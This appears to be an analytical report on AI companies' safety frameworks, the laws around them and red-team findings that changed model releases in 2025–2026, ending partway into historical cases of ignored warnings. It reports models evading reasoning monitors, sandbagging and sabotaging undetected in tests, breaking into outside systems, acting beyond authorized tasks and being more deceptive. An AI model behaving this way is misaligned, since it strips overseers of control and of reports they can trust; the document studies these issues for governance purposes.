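The argument that a company cannot meet later requirements alone is stronger for some promises than for others. One company may be unable to secure its models against the best state hackers, but it can always stop training a model. Whether promising to stop would help depends largely on how rivals would behave, and nobody has good evidence on that.

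*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, takes a middle position. It describes the roadmap and Risk Reports as valuable, although they still rely mostly on self-reporting. On balance, it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies react.

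GovAI's conclusion is convincing if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. Nobody can know whether it would have, because the company changed the policy before it reached the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep. Even so, dropping a promise openly gives other people a chance to object that they would not have if the company quietly reinterpreted it.

A company can also pause without a binding rule that requires it to. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Eadicicco (2026) reports, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. However, a company that pauses by choice can also choose when to resume.

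### Clauses that depend on competitors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic make some duties depend on what rivals do, but they treat uncertainty differently.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. Even then, it may lower them only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards still protect better than the other developer's.

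Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has strong evidence about its competitors. The policy covers three situations, all set out in an appendix:

- Anthropic has a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
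- All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with similar effort. Anthropic must then make a serious effort to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay.

Neither duty to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is the situation where people worry most about a race. One duty applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only when all its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases these duties do not cover, but it does not promise to.

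The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for a single developer but dangerous when every developer follows it. Suppose five developers each account for one percentage point of a 5% chance of catastrophe. Each can truthfully argue that stopping alone would still leave a 4% chance. If all five continue for that reason, the chance stays at 5%, even though all of them might prefer that everyone stop.

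Anthropic's policy requires a public explanation if the company considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small contribution plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, but they do not reduce the risk from other developers.

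If every company adopted OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, they could all lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. The ban on meaningfully increasing overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but each company would probably judge its own reduction to be small. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so competitors can affect its decisions even when it does not use the special clause.

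Google DeepMind acknowledges a milder form of the same dependence. According to ConductAtlas, its framework says the company's security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

One answer is for developers to commit jointly. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's June 2026 argument that a pause by one developer would mostly let another take the lead. Several well-resourced developers would have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. These are mostly the same questions a single company must settle when writing an if-then commitment, but a joint pause would not put one developer at a disadvantage.

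### What the law adds

A law can require a company to publish a safety framework, to follow the one it has published, or to stop when a model is too dangerous. The first two duties can be much weaker than the third, because a company can meet both by publishing a weak framework and following it, and may never have to hold back a model.

Most new law on safety frameworks is about publication. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer writes the framework and can usually weaken its commitments legally, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

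The law may not enforce the safety commitments that get public attention. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaching the better-known policy therefore does not necessarily break the law.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports give officials a record of what went wrong, which a framework can't provide because it describes only what a company intends to do.

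The European Union's rules come closer to a duty to stop. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. But they define "acceptable" themselves, so the strength of the duty depends on the criteria they choose. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

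Some people in the industry consider publication insufficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", though they had seemed to be all that was possible. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with much stronger duties. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would have a clear trigger and deadline. It would also bind competitors, which would remove the main reason for the clauses about rivals. None of this was law by early December.

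The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements so far. Amodei notes that the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to placing evaluators inside companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against. An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own rules, but the agreement does not legally require the company to stop.

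### Whether findings reach the people who decide

A commitment with a clear trigger can still fail if the person who decides never hears about the finding or hears a softened version of it. Testers usually work several levels below the chief executive, and the people between them may want a launch to go ahead.

At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends what to do. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can overrule the group or decide without it. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster". This keeps a small panel from holding up every launch, but it also means a warning has no effect unless the leadership supports it or the board steps in. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material.

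In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. A company can move such work to other teams without doing less of it, but testers who report to a product's managers may find it harder to deliver bad news about that product.

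Anthropic staff comment on each draft Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive those comments before they decide. The board and the trust also receive them, normally after the decision. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously to more than one person, including an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer can go to a board member. The company promises to protect people who report a breach, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

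In July 2026 Anthropic stopped giving the complete report to all employees with ordinary clearance. At least 200 people now receive it, and the others get a version with a few redactions. This makes a leak less likely, but it also reduces the chance that someone with the right knowledge notices a mistake.

Outside reviewers can raise findings that managers would rather not hear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. It sets rules for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. On-site reviewers can learn things that aren't in a written report, but only if employees feel free to talk to them.

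OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a month earlier raised doubts about that. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

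The public evidence does not establish which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to protect secrets, especially about dangerous abilities or weaknesses in its security. An employee can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule, but a company can also apply such a rule selectively to people who cause trouble.

Whoever is right, an employee who has found a worrying result and is unsure what they may tell an outside assessor now has a strong reason to say less. Clear written rules on what staff can share, agreed with the assessors beforehand, would reduce that uncertainty. They would help most if OpenAI is right that the three researchers misjudged a boundary. If the researchers are right, employees would also need someone outside the chain of command to protect them when they used those rules.

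## Red-team findings that changed AI releases, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several test findings reached decision-makers and led companies to change their plans. The fullest record is of OpenAI's decisions about hacking, because the company announced each step and published much of the evidence.

### OpenAI treats a model as High

The first sign was a steep rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. On December 10, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, attack well-defended systems through zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know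 about. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI linked the increase particularly to models working longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks possible.

No model had reached High by then, so OpenAI was acting on a trend. GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short of High, but OpenAI expected models to reach it "in the near future".

On February 5, 2026, 57 days after the December announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards that its framework requires at the High level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

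OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so the result meant only that the company could no longer use these tests to rule that level out.

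GPT-5.3-Codex clearly improved on GPT-5.2-Codex in only one of the three tests, attacks against simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older model completed 8. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries, and the networks were not hardened. On the capture-the-flag challenges, the new model did no better than the old one. On CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in real web applications that OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 90% against 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The new model also solved none of the long, multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, which the security firm Irregular ran.

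Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the decision in firmer words, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only the post would think OpenAI had found the ability, but it had only failed to rule it out.

The December warning mattered because the safeguards took months to build. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up a system to monitor conversations, and required people who often used the model for risky security work to verify their identity. If OpenAI had started only when GPT-5.3-Codex passed the tests, it would have had to hold the model back or release it with less protection.

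### "We cannot rule out" Critical

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty one level higher in its framework. After a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, it concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical, the highest level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

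OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

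The framework requires a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed its new controls and continued the rest. One can defend this by arguing that Astra was only possibly Critical at that point, or that the new controls were the required standard. But OpenAI wrote those controls itself, and outsiders had no earlier document to compare them with.

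The Astra finding added stricter controls, closer monitoring and a slower release, but it did not cause OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI paused that training on its latest models after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, so it was responding to damage that had already happened rather than to a test result. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks after three incidents of its own.

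OpenAI kept its largest planned training run, meant for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer while it ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards and collect evidence about how the models behaved. It restarted the run on August 28.

### How OpenAI confirmed the finding

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, into working attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to treat this score as weaker evidence than it looks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor,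 GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set too, and discovered and used two zero-days while doing the tasks.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and the core of a hardened operating system, some standard tools, and a goal. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

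Other tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long, multi-stage attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI): breaking out of software like that used inside the company | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

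Irregular's results also contain the best argument against the finding. The firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's definition requires zero-day attacks on "many" hardened systems, while the system card describes expert-led successes on two. So it is debatable whether Astra strictly met the definition. The case for special safeguards is much stronger, because Astra can break into a current browser without help.

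OpenAI took 25 days to go from "we cannot rule it out" to a definite answer. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but never got a definite answer about that model. The difference is mostly because testers can try out an attack on a browser directly, which they cannot do with a pathogen.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At first, the public version did defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers the advanced functions and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. The company warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*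 (2026) notes that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own systems.

### Whether OpenAI's framework worked

On one view, the framework worked as OpenAI intended. The company acted on a result it couldn't yet confirm, made it public within a day, and slowed the model down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking. Later tests supported the suspicion.

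The opposing view is that OpenAI set the test, graded it, wrote the standard for the safeguards and decided that it had met that standard, all in 27 days. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and calls a race between unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Karpf was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, but the objection applies at least as well to Astra.

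Several details support the sceptics. OpenAI restarted the training run for Astra's successors four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical. The safeguards also had known weaknesses. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who tried 20 prompts drawn at random from the set would still have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on the filters and account monitoring around it.

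OpenAI relied partly on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning to catch harmful actions by the model itself. It reported in the system card that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being noticed, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Six days after the release, the company added a caution that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

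The terms of Astra's release visibly changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the finding delayed the release, because the company had not announced a date to compare with September 3.

The August finding gave OpenAI 27 days to prepare for misuse by customers, but no lead time for damage that Astra might do inside the company, because the model already had the ability. Twenty-seven days would probably have been too short to prepare to release a model like this if OpenAI had started from nothing, but the company had been strengthening its hacking safeguards with every release since February. The warnings of December and February therefore gave more useful notice than the one in August.

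By September, less than a year after the jump from 27% to 76%, OpenAI had retired both the capture-the-flag challenges behind the first warning and CVE-Bench. Its models had reached the top of both tests, so further gains in ability would no longer show in the scores.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited release to Claude Mythos Preview, which Axios describes as the company's most cyber-capable model. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, a head of product there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

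The two companies restricted access at different points. Anthropic first gave the model to a chosen group, then released a safer version about two months later. OpenAI held Astra back until it could offer the public a version with the most dangerous functions blocked. Anthropic's order lets the chosen group start work sooner, which helps if they are defenders, but it also gives outsiders the stronger model before the safer one is ready.

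It is hard to know whether the caution in April was warranted, because if a restriction prevents attacks, there are no attacks to observe. Two later pieces of evidence suggest that it was at least reasonable. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at more than 16 hours, beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure, though this estimate covers software work in general and is only weak evidence about hacking. By August, a competitor, OpenAI, had a model that could break into a hardened browser, and it also decided to limit access despite a strong commercial incentive to sell the model without restrictions.

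About five months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, another company released Astra, a model that could find and exploit zero-days by itself. Anthropic's restriction could therefore give defenders only roughly that long to fix old flaws before such models became common.

A finding from outside the company had a much faster effect. In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The blog post *AI #173* identifies the models as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and says both were shut down. The administration said it acted because of a jailbreak of Fable, which it had learned about from Amazon. Officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and later complained that instead of shutting the model down, he had explained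 why there was no need to.

In this case, a weakness in a safeguard, rather than a new ability, changed a release, although no threshold had been set in advance. A government that can issue an order on a Friday afternoon can respond faster than most company frameworks allow. But because there was no published standard of evidence, the company could not have known what would trigger such an order, and outsiders cannot judge whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify it.

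### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, an observed or expected doubling in the speed of AI progress. It based this on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the Astra case, OpenAI had instead acted on tests of what a model could do.

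According to figures Anthropic published in June, reported by Quartz (2026), Claude was contributing more than 80% of the company's code, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

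None of these figures shows that progress had doubled. Lines of code don't measure discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Even if the survey was right, the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up can limit overall progress. Suppose AI quadruples the speed of work that takes up half the time needed to improve a model, but doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole process then takes five eighths of the time, so it is only 1.6 times as fast. To double the overall speed, AI would have to make two thirds of the process four times as fast.

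METR published a more direct estimate five days before the filing, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it had understated the acceleration.

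METR estimated that a doubling was already happening, while Anthropic declared its threshold met only because it expected one. These statements can both be true because METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold covers AI progress as a whole. If half of that progress has doubled in pace and the other half continues as before, the overall pace is 1.5 times the old one, which is still below the threshold. METR has found elsewhere that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment.

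Still, if progress had sped up more by August than the risk report acknowledged, Anthropic may have been close to the threshold, or past it, when it published that report. The company declared the threshold met on the basis of expectations, so it did not have to say when the observed pace would have been enough.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence because Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would partly show others how to do it. But outsiders then have to trust METR's summary of evidence that the company being assessed chose to withhold.

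OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion about its own model two months earlier. It judged that Astra did not reach High, the lower of its two levels for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a capable mid-career research engineer. Astra solved 78% of a set of real problems from OpenAI's research experiments, below the score the company treats as a sign of High. The models may differ, but the two conclusions could both be right even if they don't, because OpenAI asked what Astra could do at the time and Anthropic asked how fast AI development as a whole would soon be moving.

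A trigger based on a forecast makes most sense for a self-reinforcing danger, because a company that waited for confirmation would be waiting while its models improved at the faster rate. However, nobody can check a forecast of faster progress until events settle it, whereas a test can show whether an exploit works. A company under commercial pressure could just as easily report that it expects no doubling. Forecast triggers therefore depend more than test triggers on outside assessors who see the data and can publish what they think.

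It is hard to say how much lead time Anthropic's declaration gave. In principle, the lead time was the period between the declaration and the expected doubling. But METR estimated that the doubling had already happened for well-specified tasks, so the forecast was late for at least those tasks.

Anthropic's policy requires a delay at this threshold only under certain conditions, such as a clear lead over competitors. The company described what it did next as voluntary.

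### The delays of late 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. News reports differed on what the company had delayed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay in the public release.

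*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model". Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. The delay was to last at least six weeks and run from November to January. Amodei's essay also describes two other delays, which are easy to confuse with this one, but it gives the six-week figure only for pretraining. As Johnson quotes the essay, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

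The pretraining delay is unusual because the model didn't exist yet, so no finding about it could have caused the delay. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision either. Anthropic waited so that it could improve its weight security and alignment, which it had decided were not yet good enough for the next generation. Amodei added that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Researchers proposed a similar approach in 2023, in which developers would use what they learn from weaker models to decide whether to start training a stronger one.

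If time horizons double every 129 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, they grow by about 25% during a six-week delay. The delay is larger relative to a developer's lead over its competitors. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

At the same time, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve later models. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for a future law, though competitors don't have to match it. Anthropic also gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to its employees'. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment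 and safety was another real sacrifice, which people who looked only at the six weeks would miss.

Some critics think all of this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

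The disagreement between Lifland and Amodei depends on how much safety work can be done in a given amount of time. A six-week delay may make a real difference if Anthropic mainly needs to finish security projects it already knows how to build, but it changes very little if nobody yet knows how to align much more capable models.

OpenAI held back a model that autumn because of its behavior. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI did not need to show that GPT-6.1 Astra could do anything new. Its predecessor was already Critical for hacking and on the market, and the new model tended to use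 its abilities in worse ways.

An alignment fault calls for a different response from a capability finding. When OpenAI learned that Astra could break into hardened systems, it could expect later models to be able to do the same, so it built safeguards it would keep needing. An alignment fault may affect only one version, which OpenAI could drop and replace by training another. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

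For the same reason, alignment results seem to give less warning of how the next model will behave. On September 1, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had failed the company's tests. Extrapolating from the September result would not have predicted this, which is a good reason to test each version's behavior afresh, however well the last one did.

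## Warnings that were ignored

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their plans because of findings about their models. In other cases, people received a warning and carried on much as before. Almost any disaster has some warning in its past, so it makes sense to call a warning "ignored" only if it meets four conditions:

- It was specific about what could go wrong and how.
- It reached someone with the power to act.
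- That person could have done something useful in the time available.
- Little happened as a result.

We can blame the response alone only when all four conditions hold. If a warning fails one of the first three, the remedy is different: better testing if the warning was vague, better reporting if it never arrived, and earlier testing if it came too late.

### Why warnings look better afterwards

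Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. Those who heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than those who heard none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

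Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* concludes that American officials had enough relevant information before the attack, but it was buried in too much that was irrelevant. She called clues to the real danger signals, and the irrelevant or misleading clues around them noise. In 1941 officials had many signs that Japan was about to go to war, but a lot of them pointed to Southeast Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union. After the attack, the clues that had pointed to Hawaii were easy to pick out.

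People who collect only disasters make warnings look even better. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 equally specific warnings and disaster follows five of them. Someone who studies the five disasters finds a good warning before every one. But an official reading any of those warnings at the time should have put the chance of disaster at 0.5%. (Acting could still be right at 0.5%, if a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm.)

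According to PBS (2006), only two of more than 200 US homeland security exercises listed for 2004 were about hurricanes. Hurricane Pam, an exercise held that year, imagined a storm flooding New Orleans. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) mentions that the contract for Pam also covered planning for an earthquake zone in the central United States. Pam became famous because Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans a year later.

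The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that some warning failures are unavoidable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and Betts thought the leaders who interpret it make the crucial mistakes more often than the analysts who supply it. The obvious remedies also cause problems. If analysts report every possible attack, leaders get so many false alarms that they stop listening. If an organization appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues may start treating the objections as a ritual. Betts expected reforms to make failures somewhat rarer but not end them.

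Betts was writing about enemies who hide their intentions. A red team usually measures a weakness, such as how often a fake bomb gets past a scanner. The result can be quite clear, but it doesn't show whether or when anyone will exploit the weakness.

### The 1932 raid on Pearl Harbor

At dawn on Sunday, February 7, 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell launched about 150 planes from two aircraft carriers north of Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, in a simulated attack. It was part of a joint Army and Navy exercise. One purpose of the exercise, according to the Joint Board's plan, *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, was to test Hawaii's defenses against air, surface and land attack. Almost ten years later, also on a Sunday morning, planes from Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor from the north.

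Popular accounts make the resemblance even closer. Station HYPO's *The First Attack Pearl Harbor February 7 1932* (2017) reports that Yarnell's planes hit battleships with sacks of flour, that no defending plane left the ground, and that the umpires declared a complete success. Yarnell's own report, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), conflicts with much of this. It lists airfields, anti-aircraft batteries and Army depots as the raid's targets, but no ships at anchor, and records that Army fighters attacked two of Yarnell's planes.

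Time's *ARMY & NAVY* reported as the exercise began that the defenders expected an attack aimed at Pearl Harbor. They had put dummy planes on one airfield and moved their ammunition out of the depot that Yarnell's crews bombed.

The umpires were much less impressed than later writers. Yarnell's report shows 26 planes lost to enemy action by the next morning, while American Heritage's *Early Warning* says the umpires ruled that anti-aircraft fire had hit 45. After more fighting on February 10, the umpires ruled one carrier's flight deck out of action and left Yarnell with 52 planes. American Heritage quotes their conclusion that it was "doubtful" whether carriers could attack a well-defended Oahu without risking damage to themselves and heavy losses of planes.

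Yarnell objected that umpires often worked from incomplete information and followed rules that could produce artificial results. He estimated that the first raid would have made Ford Island, in the middle of Pearl Harbor, useless as a base for servicing aircraft.

But Yarnell's report did not warn that an enemy would try the same thing. He thought an attacker would more likely set up air bases on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He considered it "hardly likely" that any nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defenses when it had other means. American Heritage portrays Yarnell as arguing that the raid called for rethinking naval tactics. He may have argued that elsewhere, but his report gave the Navy a reason to discount the danger.

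The right people heard about the raid, since Yarnell's distribution list includes the fleet's senior commanders, the Naval War College and the naval district responsible for Pearl Harbor. They learned from the exercise, but mainly about how to attack. The historical analyst Shane Reilly writes in War Room, an Army War College journal, that senior admirals concluded the next war would require more carriers and more ships to protect them. Army and Marine officers used the exercise to improve how they landed troops.

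Admiral Yarnell's raid showed how an attack could succeed, but it is a poor example of an ignored warning. It didn't identify a particular enemy or date, and Yarnell himself thought a real attack of that kind unlikely. His judgment depended on how many carriers a nation could risk, and that number had grown by 1941, when Japan sent six, three times as many as Yarnell had. A finding like this needs a condition for reopening it, such as a rival navy reaching a certain number of carriers, but Yarnell's report didn't include one.

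Some officers reconsidered. In March 1941 Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, who commanded Army and Navy air forces in Hawaii, warned that a surprise dawn attack from carriers was a serious danger. Their warning was more specific and timely than the one from the 1932 raid. The best precaution was to search the ocean in every direction, but they reported that they had too few planes and crews to do this for more than a short period.

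### The Federal Aviation Administration's red team

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. The team's four to eight members tried to get past airport security the way terrorists might. They hid fake bombs among other things in a bag, whereas inspectors in ordinary FAA tests used uncluttered bags, where the person watching the X-ray screen could easily see the bomb.

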